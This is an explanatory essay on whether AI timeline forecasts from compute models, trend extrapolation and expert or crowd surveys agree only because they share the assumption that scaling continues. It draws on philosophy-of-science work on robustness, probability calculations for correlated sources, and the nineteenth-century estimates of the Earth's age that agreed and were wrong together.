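# Do AI timeline forecasts all depend on continued scaling?

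## The forecasting methods and the claim that they agree

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. It is usually a probability distribution over dates. People summarize it by its median, the year by which the forecaster sees a 50 percent chance of AI reaching that level. Most timelines forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level, although many forecasters set the bar higher or lower.

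In 2020, the central estimates in AI timeline forecasts were around mid-century or later. Many are now in the 2030s, and some are only a few years away. The forecasts come from models of computing power, extrapolation of measured trends, and the pooled judgment of crowds and experts. All three kinds of forecast have moved towards earlier dates, and readers often treat this agreement as evidence in itself. It would be weaker evidence if every method assumed that computing power and AI capability will keep growing as they have recently. A lasting change in one of those growth rates, called a trend break, could then make all the forecasts wrong.

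### Three families of method

A compute model estimates how much computation it would take to train a system with the target ability, then projects the year in which a developer could afford that much. The best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for the funder Open Philanthropy, based its estimate on the human brain and its evolution. According to Convergence Analysis' 2024 review, *Timelines to Transformative AI*, the report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. "Transformative" means able to change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

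Trend extrapolation starts from a measured series, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems), and extends the line. The series that forecasters now cite most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI system should succeed half the time. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at nearly five hours. Three more doublings would bring the horizon to about forty hours, a full working week. If it doubles every seven months, the rate that METR (2026) reported for 2019 to 2025, it would reach forty hours around late summer 2027. If it doubles every four months, which is Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of the current pace in Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines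 Update*, it would reach forty hours about now, at the end of 2026.

The remaining family of methods consists of asking people for their predictions. Platforms such as Metaculus pool predictions from many forecasters and score their accuracy, while surveys question AI researchers. In early 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2033, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND. The largest survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers, gave a median of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

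### Compute, algorithms and scaling laws

In AI, "compute" means computing resources, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about ten-thousandfold in all. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips.

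They also learned to do more with each operation. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a threefold gain in a year means that a third of the operations now suffice for last year's result. Effective compute combines the two: it is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate its growth from three yearly factors, namely computation per dollar (1.5), spending on hardware (2.5) and algorithmic efficiency (3):

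1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold growth a year. At that pace, effective compute grows by a factor of a thousand in three years and ten billion in ten years. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

The hardware factor looks the safest. Epoch AI reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, almost exactly the DeepMind figure. Spending is less clear. Epoch AI also reports a factor of 2.5, but for the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dates that rate from 2024 and describes it as a slowdown after a surge in 2023. Since computing power already includes the improvement in the chips, the figure implies that spending on them has grown by only about 1.7 times a year. The 2.5 figure is also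 hard to reconcile with the fivefold growth in training compute. Companies can give single training runs a rising share of their chips, or let the runs last longer, but they cannot do either indefinitely.

The algorithmic factor is the least certain. Genewein and colleagues use a value of 3 from older studies but cite a newer study that found about 6, which would raise the product from 11 to more than 22. A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives three estimates that seem close, with the compute requirement halving every 8, 6 or 7½ months. The first is Epoch AI's figure for the compute needed to train a model to a set performance. The second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The third is based on the falling price of *running* openly available models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Because these estimates are for different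 quantities, their similarity does little to confirm any of them. The same problem applies to the timelines themselves.

What links compute to performance is a scaling law, a fitted rule relating how well a model does to its compute, data and size. In its simplest form the rule is a power law,

L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the model's error on the task it trains on, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past models. Each tenfold increase in C cuts the error by the same fraction, about 11 percent if b is 0.05. Such laws have held over several orders of magnitude, though Genewein and colleagues note cases where simple versions broke down. A scaling law does not by itself give a date for AGI. For that, someone has to decide what level of error, or of compute, AGI corresponds to.

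### The case for and against counting the agreement

Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys, prediction markets and compute models as independent approaches. They observe that all of them have shifted towards earlier dates, and conclude that the consistency of the shift "strengthens the signal". The Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033. The survey median moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. Cotra's model originally centred on about 2050, but gives dates around 2030 when analysts use recent trends as inputs.

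Sarma and colleagues claim agreement only on direction. They rate the movement towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal and any specific predicted year as a weak one. They warn that nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI because AGI has not arrived, that benchmarks quickly stop being useful, and that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. They also say that their analysis largely assumes that current trends in investment, scaling and improvement will continue, and they do not explore a long stagnation in detail. Their finding therefore cannot show that the forecasts would still agree if those trends broke.

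The report also discloses that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the text, with researchers directing, checking and revising it. The forecasts are public, but their independence is harder to verify, and the report uses the word "independent" loosely. For example, it describes compute growth, benchmark scores and task length as independent trend lines that can corroborate one another, although Epoch AI attributes AI progress mainly to scale. If Epoch AI is right, compute growth has been raising both benchmark scores and task length.

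The opposing view is that the agreement between timeline models may reflect little more than shared assumptions about which variables matter. A forum commenter raised this worry in the debate over *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous critic titotal (2025), attacked the forecasts behind the scenario, and thezvi discussed that critique in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. In response, the commenter wrote that most serious timeline models since Cotra's have built on similar foundations. The commenter did not call compute models wrong, but suggested using several simple models from other fields, such as economics, physics and artificial life, alongside the one elaborate kind.

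This suspicion comes without a worked-out alternative and applies more to models than to surveys. But the forecasters' own accounts support part of it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's compute model originally used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute that its milestone requires. An error in METR's measurements would therefore have carried over into the compute model, and the two would still have agreed. In August 2026 the group added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

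The surveys and crowd forecasts are less closely connected to the other methods. Convergence Analysis considers it almost certain that rapid advances such as ChatGPT prompted the sudden shift in expert opinion. It also warns of information cascades, in which people adopt a date because others hold it. Groups that react to the same news will shift together, whatever their methods.

A shared error could also make the dates too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and the general public had all expected too little. AI company leaders were mostly the exception, and were slightly too optimistic.

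### Different milestones behind similar dates

Some of the forecasts agree less than they seem to because they are about different things. Cotra forecasts AI that can do a large majority of economically valuable jobs more cheaply than people. Metaculus needs criteria that someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues judge its criteria to be less demanding than many definitions of AGI. The AI Futures Project forecasts narrower milestones. One is the "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is the "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027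 unless someone deliberately slows progress. That date neither contradicts nor confirms a Metaculus median of 2033, which is for a different milestone.

Forecasts can change greatly with the definition of the milestone. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform workers at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. Both dates had moved earlier since the previous survey, by 13 and 48 years respectively. The direction of the shift therefore holds across definitions, as Sarma and colleagues say, but two forecasts may give the same year only because of how their questions were worded.

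### Four premises in "scaling continues"

The phrase "scaling continues" covers several assumptions that could fail separately. Suppose a student interpreter's friend wants to predict when the student will be ready to work.

The friend might assume that the student's weekly hours of study will keep rising. The similar assumption in AI is the input premise, which is that physical computing power for AI will keep growing at about its recent rate. That growth depends on money, chips and electricity.

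The algorithm premise is that algorithms will keep improving at about their recent rate, letting models learn more from the same amount of computation. On the DeepMind figures, if spending on hardware stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. That holds only if researchers can keep finding better algorithms without ever-larger computers to test them on, and whether they can is disputed.

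The returns premise is that more effective compute will keep producing more capability at the recent rate. Gains could instead level off, as many students' marks do despite further study. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether steady exponential growth in effective compute would bring exponential gains in capability or only linear ones. The recent rate also depends on where one starts counting. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that training.

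The measurement premise is that gains on the measured tasks carry over to the capability being forecast. METR warns against reading an eight-hour time horizon as the ability to automate jobs, since its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark, and AI did worse on messier ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, reports tests of models on more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. On tasks like those in the original set, progress was still exponential.

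A method may need only some of these premises. A compute model includes the input and algorithm premises as growth rates. Extending METR's trend line doesn't require a figure for compute, but the trend could still slow if growth in compute has been driving it and that growth slows. A survey respondent might believe all four premises or none, but the questionnaire records only a date.

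## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Agreement between methods is evidence for their answer to the extent that they would probably have disagreed if it were wrong. Two clocks showing the same time support each other if their owners set them from different sources. If one owner copied the time from the other's clock, the clocks would agree even when both were wrong. AI timeline forecasts fall somewhere between these cases. The methods differ in many ways, but several of them may assume that growth continues.

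Philosophers of science call a conclusion robust if several independent methods reach it. They have discussed robustness for decades, mostly using examples from biology. They disagree about how independent the methods must be and how much their agreement supports the conclusion.

### Levins's proposal

The idea comes from the population biologist Richard Levins, whose paper *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) described a problem faced by anyone modelling a complicated system. A faithful model of species that interact and evolve might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would take a lifetime to measure. Nobody could solve the equations or make sense of the solution. Biologists therefore use simple models that they know are partly false, and then cannot tell whether a result comes from the biology in the model or from the simplifications.

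Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If they all lead to the same result, that result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

One example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live under a wide range of conditions. Levins derived it from a model with two distinct habitats and again from a model with a continuous range of habitats. Both models assumed that a species moves towards the best possible arrangement, and both ignored genetics. Levins saw these shared simplifications as a gap and added a third model, with a single gene in two variants, which gave the same result.

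Another claim did not. It holds that a population able to grow quickly will have a smaller average size, and it follows from the standard logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r is its capacity for growth and K is the number that the environment can support, which varies. A biologist named Leigh had derived the same claim from a quite different model, of predators and prey with no fixed K. Levins traced the agreement to a feature of both models: a high r makes a population crash faster when it is too large, as well as recover faster when it is small. Nobody had meant r to have that effect, and real populations may not behave that way. Even in the simple model, the result can reverse if one subtracts a term px for losses to outside predators. In a constant environment the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. So Levins's first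 account of robustness already included two different models that agreed because of an unintended assumption in both.

### Illusory robustness

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea beyond models in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), applying it to measurements, experiments and even the senses, as when people both see and touch an object. In his procedure, an investigator analyses several independent ways of reaching a result, looks for what stays the same across them, works out the conditions under which it does, and explains any exceptions.

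Wimsatt took the arithmetic from reliability theory. If an argument has m steps and each goes wrong with probability p, the whole argument succeeds with probability (1 − p)^m, which makes long arguments fragile. If instead m separate arguments support one conclusion and each fails with probability p, they all fail with probability p^m. Four arguments that each fail 30 percent of the time would fail together less than 1 percent of the time.

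That holds only if the failures are independent. A common-cause error is a single fault that makes several methods wrong at once, as happened with nineteenth-century estimates of the age of the Earth. Suppose each of the four arguments still fails 30 percent of the time, but 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a fault shared by all four. The chance that all four fail is then just over 20 percent, and adding a hundred more arguments with the same fault would not bring it below 20 percent.

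Wimsatt used the term "illusory robustness" for agreement between methods wrongly presumed to be independent. His example was group selection, in which evolution favours traits because they help whole groups survive or multiply. In 1978 the biologist Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, and nearly all implied that it rarely matters. The models were simplified in different ways, and their builders included people sympathetic to group selection as well as sceptics. Yet in Wade's experiments on flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm opposing individual selection.

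Wade reexamined the models and found five widely shared assumptions. Every model made at least three, and five models made all of them. All five assumptions were false, and each made group selection look weaker than it is. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction affect selection far more.

Wimsatt blamed the modellers' habit of seeing a group as just a collection of individuals, which they could share without copying one another. AI forecasters could likewise share an assumption that they all find natural, even though some hope for early AGI and others fear it. Wimsatt also warned that even the best investigators can miss shared assumptions for a long time. In the beetle case, an experiment exposed them, whereas a thirteenth model might well have made the same assumptions. Forecasters can't run an experiment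 on the date of AGI, but they can test some of the premises behind their forecasts.

### The objection from shared assumptions

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, rejected the idea that agreement between models is evidence in its own right. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, reconstructs their argument in three cases. If a scientist knows that at least one of the models is true, anything that follows from all of them is true. If the scientist knows that all the models are false, their common result may be false too. If the scientist doesn't know whether any model is true, agreement doesn't settle whether the result is true. Since simplified models are all strictly false, scientists are hardly ever in the first case, the only one in which agreement would help.

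Orzack and Sober also objected to the word "independent". Levins's method requires the models to share a biological assumption, so they cannot be independent.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that sorting whole models into true and false misses the point, because useful models are partly true and partly false. Suppose the models share a core, C, and differ in their other parts, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies a result R when combined with each of these parts, and the parts cover every admissible alternative, then C alone implies R. Real lists of alternatives are incomplete, but the wider the range they cover, the safer the inference. Levins denied that this reasoning replaces observation, which scientists need both to choose the core and to test its predictions.

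According to the reply, agreement is useful only for showing that a shared result, R, follows from a shared assumption, C. Levins concluded that R itself is strongly supported only if we are also confident in C. For AI timelines, C might be the claim that computing power and capability keep growing at their recent rates, and R the arrival of AGI by 2040. If forecasters vary all their other assumptions and still get R, they have good reason to think that continued growth would bring AGI by 2040, but no evidence that growth will continue.

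Weisberg makes the "if" explicit. A robust theorem, on this account, says that if a certain structure is present and nothing interferes, a certain result follows. The main example concerns a pesticide that kills both predators and their prey. In the simplest model, the average ratio of predators to prey is

rb/m

where r is the growth rate of the prey, b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the death rate of the predators. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and the prey gain relative to the predators. This still holds when modellers add a limit on the number of prey, or on how much a predator can eat. The same simple model also implies that both populations will oscillate forever, but that result disappears with a slight change to the equations.

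In Weisberg's other example, which is closer to forecasting, a biologist has watched a population follow a logistic curve for 20 generations. The biologist may reasonably expect the pattern to continue, but that expectation is risky. It is much safer to say that *if* the population keeps growing logistically, the logistic equation will predict its size. A timeline based on continued growth also combines a claim that growth will continue with a claim about what will happen if it does. Agreement among growth-based methods supports only the second, safer claim.

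Weisberg is more optimistic about sufficiently varied sets of models. If they all contain a structure, he thinks the real system very likely contains it too. The group-selection models are a reason to doubt this, because they varied a good deal and their shared assumptions were still false. Modellers sometimes all make the same assumption because it is convenient. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* argues that a result may be false because every model contains the same false component, and that high confidence requires showing that the result depends on no false assumption. The philosopher Aki Lehtinen holds that robustness can confirm a result indirectly without making it highly probable.

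### Ruling out rival explanations

If methods can't be perfectly independent, forecasters need another way to tell which differences between them are useful. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, draws one from the history of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. The unusual shape of that plant's pollen might have caused the motion, so Brown tried other plants and saw the same thing. Some vital force in living matter might have caused it, but powdered minerals moved too. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. When the physicist Jean Perrin reviewed the evidence in 1913, the remaining explanation was that unseen movements within the liquid were pushing the particles.

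Most of these experiments were very similar, but each helped by ruling out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. In Schupbach's account, a new method supports a hypothesis when we should expect the same result again if the hypothesis is true, but a different result if some remaining rival is true. How much support it adds depends on how plausible the rival was to begin with and how well it fitted the earlier results.

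Suppose the earlier results give H a probability of 50 percent, one rival 30 percent, and all other explanations 20 percent. A new method then gives a result that the rival rules out but everything else predicts. H rises to 50/70, or about 71 percent. If the rival had also predicted the result, H would have stayed at 50 percent, however different the new method looked from the earlier ones.

One hypothesis is that AGI will arrive in the 2030s. A rival hypothesis is that the methods give dates in the 2030s only because they all extend recent growth, which will not last. Another method that extends recent growth would give an early date whichever hypothesis is true, so its result could not count against the rival. It would be more useful to add a method that could give an early date without assuming continued growth, or one that would give a later date if growth were about to end.

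Philosophers dispute whether the account works as well for models as for experiments. Brown's minerals could have stayed still, whereas a model's output follows from what its builder put in. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the account's limits when the methods are models. The earlier *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021) criticises a different defence of agreement between models, arguing that the probabilistic independence it requires is unfeasible.

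### Independence given the hypothesis

The independence at issue is not the everyday kind. Two accurate thermometers in the same room give closely related readings, because both respond to the temperature. What matters is whether the readings have any further connection once the temperature is fixed. Results R₁ and R₂ are independent *conditional on* a hypothesis H when

P(R₁ and R₂ | H) = P(R₁ | H) × P(R₂ | H)

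where the vertical bar means "given". For the two results to count as separate pieces of evidence about H, the same equation must also hold with "not H" in place of H. That second requirement is usually the harder one to meet, because it concerns how often the methods would agree on a wrong answer.

Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50 percent, and each of two methods favours it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. One favourable result multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to 80 percent. If the methods are conditionally independent, a second favourable result multiplies the odds by four again, which raises the probability to 94 percent. If the second method always repeats the first, the probability stays at 80 percent.

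Now suppose that half the time the second method repeats the first method's result, and otherwise it works independently. The probability that both favour the hypothesis is 0.72 if it is true (half of 0.8 plus half of 0.64) and 0.12 if it is false (half of 0.2 plus half of 0.04). When both favour it, the odds that it is true are 6 to 1, or 86 percent. The overlap removes more than half, but not all, of what a fully independent second method would have added.

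Schupbach points out that even Brown's experiments fail this test. If a vital force had caused the motion, seeing it in one kind of pollen would have made it more likely in the next. Schupbach therefore doesn't use conditional independence to define useful diversity. But multiplying the odds at full strength is correct only when conditional independence holds. Methods that assume continued growth violate it in the most important case. If AGI is far off because growth is about to stall, they will all give dates that are too early.

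### Shared premises, shared data and copying

Forecasts can overlap for several reasons, each with a different remedy. The simplest reason is copying, as in the information cascades that Convergence Analysis warned about. A copied forecast adds no evidence, so the remedy is to trace the dates back to the original estimates and count each estimate once.

Forecasters may also reason separately from some of the same data. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses how a decision maker should pool opinions from experts who share data. Suppose two forecasters each average ten equally good measurements, five of which they have in common. They have fifteen distinct measurements between them, but the average of their two answers is only as precise as an average of about thirteen, because it counts the shared five twice. Someone who knew which five were shared could recover the precision of all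 fifteen. The AI Futures Project's compute model overlapped with trend extrapolation in this way while it relied on METR's time horizons.

A shared premise is harder to spot. Two forecasters who have never met and who use separate data can both assume that growth will continue. Checking their data for duplicates or asking whether they read each other's work will not reveal this assumption, and more data of the same sort will not correct it. Forecasters can address the problem with evidence about whether growth will continue and with methods that do not assume it will.

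### A ceiling on the probability

The effect of a shared premise on a forecast is easy to calculate. Let T be the claim that present trends persist, and let A be the arrival of AGI by some chosen date. The probability of A is

P(A) = P(T) × P(A | T) + P(not T) × P(A | not T)

As an illustration, suppose that trends persist with probability 0.7, and that the probability of arrival is 0.8 if they do and 0.2 if they don't. Then

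P(A) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

Now add more methods, all of which assume that trends persist and all of which predict arrival by the chosen date. They have a bearing only on the 0.8. Even if there were so many of them that the 0.8 rose to 1, the total would be

P(A) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76

No further agreement of this kind can take the forecast past 0.76. Evidence of other kinds works on the other numbers:

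| New evidence | Change | Probability of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.62 |
| Any number of agreeing methods that assume persistence | 0.8 rises to 1 | at most 0.76 |
| Evidence that the trends are likely to persist | 0.7 rises to 0.9 | 0.74 |
| A method that works even if the trends break | 0.2 rises to 0.5 | 0.71 |

In this example, a fairly modest finding about the premise is worth almost as much as complete certainty about what follows from it.

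Agreement of this kind also makes the forecast more sensitive to the premise. At the outset, news that the trends had broken would lower the probability from 0.62 to 0.2. At the ceiling, where the forecasters would have felt more confident before the news, it would lower the probability from 0.76 to 0.2.

The ceiling stays fixed only if the added methods don't change the 0.7 or the 0.2. A method with a record of accurate short-range predictions might raise the 0.7 a little, because its success would show that the trends had held so far, but the evidence would be that record, not the agreement between methods. The 0.2 also has to cover both slowdowns and speed-ups. It would be right if, for example, seven in eight breaks were slowdowns with a 0.1 chance of arrival and one in eight was a speed-up with a 0.9 chance. Someone who thought speed-ups more likely would choose a higher number, which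 would raise the ceiling. Trends can also weaken without breaking completely. Covering those cases adds terms to the sum, but a method that assumes full persistence still affects only the term for full persistence.

### What overlapping methods are worth

For a numerical estimate, such as the year in which AGI will arrive, the cost of overlap can take the form of an effective number of sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case there are n equally accurate estimates, and the errors of any two have the same correlation r, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the errors move in lockstep. The effective number is then

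n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which equals the average's expected squared error when the estimates have no overall bias. If each estimate has variance s², the average of n independent estimates has variance s²/n. A correlation of r between estimates raises this to s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and dividing s² by that figure gives the effective number.

With a correlation of r = 0.6, two methods are worth 1.25 independent ones, four are worth 4/2.8, or about 1.4, and ten are worth less than 1.6. As the number of methods grows, the value approaches 1/r, so no number of methods is worth more than about 1.7. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that the value of further information can fall very rapidly when sources are dependent. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a later paper on the same problem, calls their result surprising.

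Each method's error can be treated as the sum of a part that all the methods share and a part of its own. A correlation of 0.6 then means that the shared part accounts for 60 percent of the variance. Averaging shrinks the separate parts but not the shared one. Suppose each method has a typical error of ten years. Averaging four independent methods would cut this to five years, but with a correlation of 0.6 it falls only to 8.4 years, and no number of methods can bring it below 7.7. Because the shared error moves all the dates in the same direction, they would typically scatter by only about six years, which makes them look more accurate than they are. A tight cluster of dates may therefore be a result of error the methods share.

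The formula assumes that the estimates are for the same quantity, have no overall bias and are equally accurate, and that every pair has the same correlation. Treating the average as a full summary of the information also requires the errors to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Clemen and Winkler focused on that case because it is tractable and often a reasonable approximation.

AI timeline forecasts fit none of these assumptions well. They often predict different milestones, and nobody can measure the correlation between their errors before AGI arrives, so 0.6 is only an illustration. Some methods are probably more accurate than others, which can make the loss worse. If one method's typical error is twice another's and their errors correlate at 0.5, the less accurate method adds nothing. A single correlation may also miss the main danger, which is that methods whose errors are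 unrelated in ordinary years can all go wrong together when a trend breaks.

Even so, 1.4 is more than 1. Methods that share a premise differ elsewhere, so their agreement gives some protection against mistakes in the parts that differ. If a compute model based on the human brain and an extrapolated benchmark give the same date, the date is less likely to come from a bad estimate of the brain's computing power or an odd choice of test. But if both methods assume growth, their agreement is not evidence that this assumption is right.

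A shared premise may also have good independent support. Schupbach mentions the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd's argument about 14 climate models, all of which include rising greenhouse gas concentrations as a key cause of warming. Physics supports that premise whether or not the models agree. The premise that AI will keep advancing at its recent rate has a much shorter record and no comparable physical law behind it.

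By the same arithmetic, a fifth method that avoids the shared error entirely would raise the total from 1.4 independent methods to about 2.4, even if it were no more accurate than the other four. Adding any number of methods that overlap as much as those four do would leave it below 1.7.

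## Past estimates that agreed and were wrong together

By the end of the 1890s, scientists had estimated the age of the Earth from the heat escaping through the ground, the energy of the Sun, the thickness of the rocks and the salt in the sea. Most of their estimates were 100 million years or less. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so those estimates were too low by a factor of 45 or more.

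The estimates had several different faults, and they agreed partly because some scientists adjusted their figures to suit those of a more famous colleague. The case therefore only resembles common-cause error, in which a single fault makes every method wrong.

### Kelvin's cooling Earth

The colleague was the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. In his 1862 paper *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, Kelvin started from the observation that the ground gets warmer with depth. Heat must therefore be flowing out of the Earth, and Kelvin estimated how long the planet had been cooling.

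He imagined a solid Earth that began at one high temperature throughout, then cooled suddenly at the surface and stayed cool there. Heat moved through the interior only by conduction, passing from hotter to cooler rock while the rock itself stayed still. England, Molnar and Richter, in American Scientist (2007), compare this Earth to a roast turkey moved straight from the oven to a freezer. At first only the skin is cold, and the temperature rises steeply just beneath it. The rise becomes gentler as the cold spreads inwards, so its steepness shows how long the turkey has been in the freezer.

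The mathematician Joseph Fourier had already found the equation for conduction. If v is the temperature above that of the surface, x the depth and t the time, then

∂v/∂t = k ∂²v/∂x²

where k is the thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly heat spreads through the material. The cooled layer is thin compared with the Earth, so Kelvin could ignore the planet's curvature. If the rock starts at a temperature T above that of the surface, the solution is

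v = T × erf(x / (2√(kt)))

where erf, the error function, rises from 0 at the surface to almost 1 at great depth. Differentiating with respect to depth gives the temperature gradient:

∂v/∂x = T/√(πkt) × e^(−x²/(4kt))

At the surface x is 0 and the exponential term equals 1. The surface gradient, g, is therefore T/√(πkt), and solving for the time gives

t = T²/(πkg²)

Kelvin took T as 7,000 °F, k as 400 square feet a year (from measurements on rocks near Edinburgh) and g as 1 °F for every 50 feet, or 0.02:

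t = 7,000² / (3.14 × 400 × 0.02²) ≈ 97.5 million years

Kelvin's own rounding gave an age for the Earth of 98 million years. His formula squares both the starting temperature and the rate at which temperature rises with depth, so moderate errors in either change the age a lot. A starting temperature of 10,000 °F doubles it, and measured gradients ranged from 1 °F in 110 feet to 1 °F in 15 feet. Kelvin also admitted that scientists knew very little about how heat affects the conductivity of rock. He therefore set wide limits of 20 million to 400 million years.

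Even Kelvin's upper limit was less than a tenth of the Earth's true age. His limits allowed for errors in the numbers he put into the model, but the error was in the model itself. The numbers were reasonable, and England and colleagues report that the same calculation with the best modern values still gives only 24 million to 96 million years.

### The Sun, the rocks and the sea

Kelvin had a separate argument from the Sun. The only adequate source of sunlight that physicists knew of was gravity, which releases energy as matter falls together. Forming a sphere of uniform density, with mass M and radius R, releases

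E = 3GM²/(5R)

where G is the gravitational constant. With modern figures for the Sun, that is enough energy for about 19 million years at its present output. The astronomer Simon Newcomb made it 18 million in 1878. Kelvin at first allowed up to 100 million, since a Sun that is denser at the centre would have released more. The match with his age for the Earth probably made him more confident of both, and he later reduced his estimate to about 20 million.

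Geologists used the layered rocks that form as mud and sand settle. They divided the total thickness of the layers by the rate at which new ones build up. They could measure roughly how fast rivers wear down the land, but they had to guess how widely the sediment spreads, and Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, shows how much depended on that guess. Samuel Haughton in 1878 and Alfred Russel Wallace in 1880 both assumed 177,200 feet of rock and erosion of about one foot in 3,000 years. Haughton spread the sediment over the whole sea floor, where each foot would take 8,616 years to build up:

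177,200 × 8,616 ≈ 1.5 billion years

Wallace confined it to a coastal strip about thirty miles wide, where it would build up nineteen times faster than the land wore down:

177,200 × 3,000 / 19 ≈ 28 million years

Haughton then divided his answer by ten, without explanation, and published 153 million years.

John Joly introduced the salt method of estimating the oceans' age in 1899. It assumes that the oceans began as fresh water and that rivers have added sodium at a steady rate ever since, so their age is the sodium they contain divided by the sodium that arrives each year. *The Age of the Ocean*, an early twentieth-century article in Scientific American, puts the sodium in the sea at 14,130 trillion tons and the amount arriving each year at 158 million tons, which gives an age of 89 million years before corrections. Joly considered fourteen possible corrections, seven in each direction,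 and settled on 80 million to 90 million years. George Becker, who assumed that rivers had carried more sodium in the past, got 50 million to 70 million.

| Method | Estimate (millions of years) | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling of the Earth (Kelvin, 1862) | 98, with limits of 20 and 400 | Heat moves only by conduction through rigid rock |
| Contraction of the Sun (Newcomb, 1878) | 18 | Nuclear fusion left out |
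| Sediment (Wallace, 1880) | 28, for rocks since the Cambrian period | Guesses about rates, thicknesses and areas |
| Sediment (Geikie, 1892) | 73 to 680 | The same |
| Ocean salt (Joly, 1899) | 80 to 90 | Sodium assumed to stay in the sea |
| Modern age of the Earth | About 4,500 | |

### How the figures came to agree

Burchfield cites a later survey of twenty of the best-known estimates from 1870 to 1900. Only four were above 100 million years and none was above 250 million. Burchfield does not believe that calculations from such varied data could have agreed so well by chance.

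Haughton divided his result by ten to get 153 million years, although he did not believe that erosion had ever been ten times faster than it is now. In Burchfield's view, he forced the result towards the growing opinion that the Earth was at most a few hundred million years old. Other writers then cited the 153 million years as evidence for that opinion, without mentioning how he had reached it.

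The geologist Archibald Geikie endorsed 100 million years after reading Kelvin. For more than twenty years, other scientists cited Geikie as a separate authority for the figure, although he did not publish his own calculation until 1892. T. Mellard Reade, who had calculated 526 million years in the 1870s, lowered his estimate to 95 million in 1893 and noted with satisfaction that it was close to Geikie's. Part of the change was justified, because an ocean expedition had shown that the sea floor was not made of the sediment Reade had assumed. Geikie (1902) still gave about 100 million years as the result of the geological evidence, separately from Kelvin's physical arguments.

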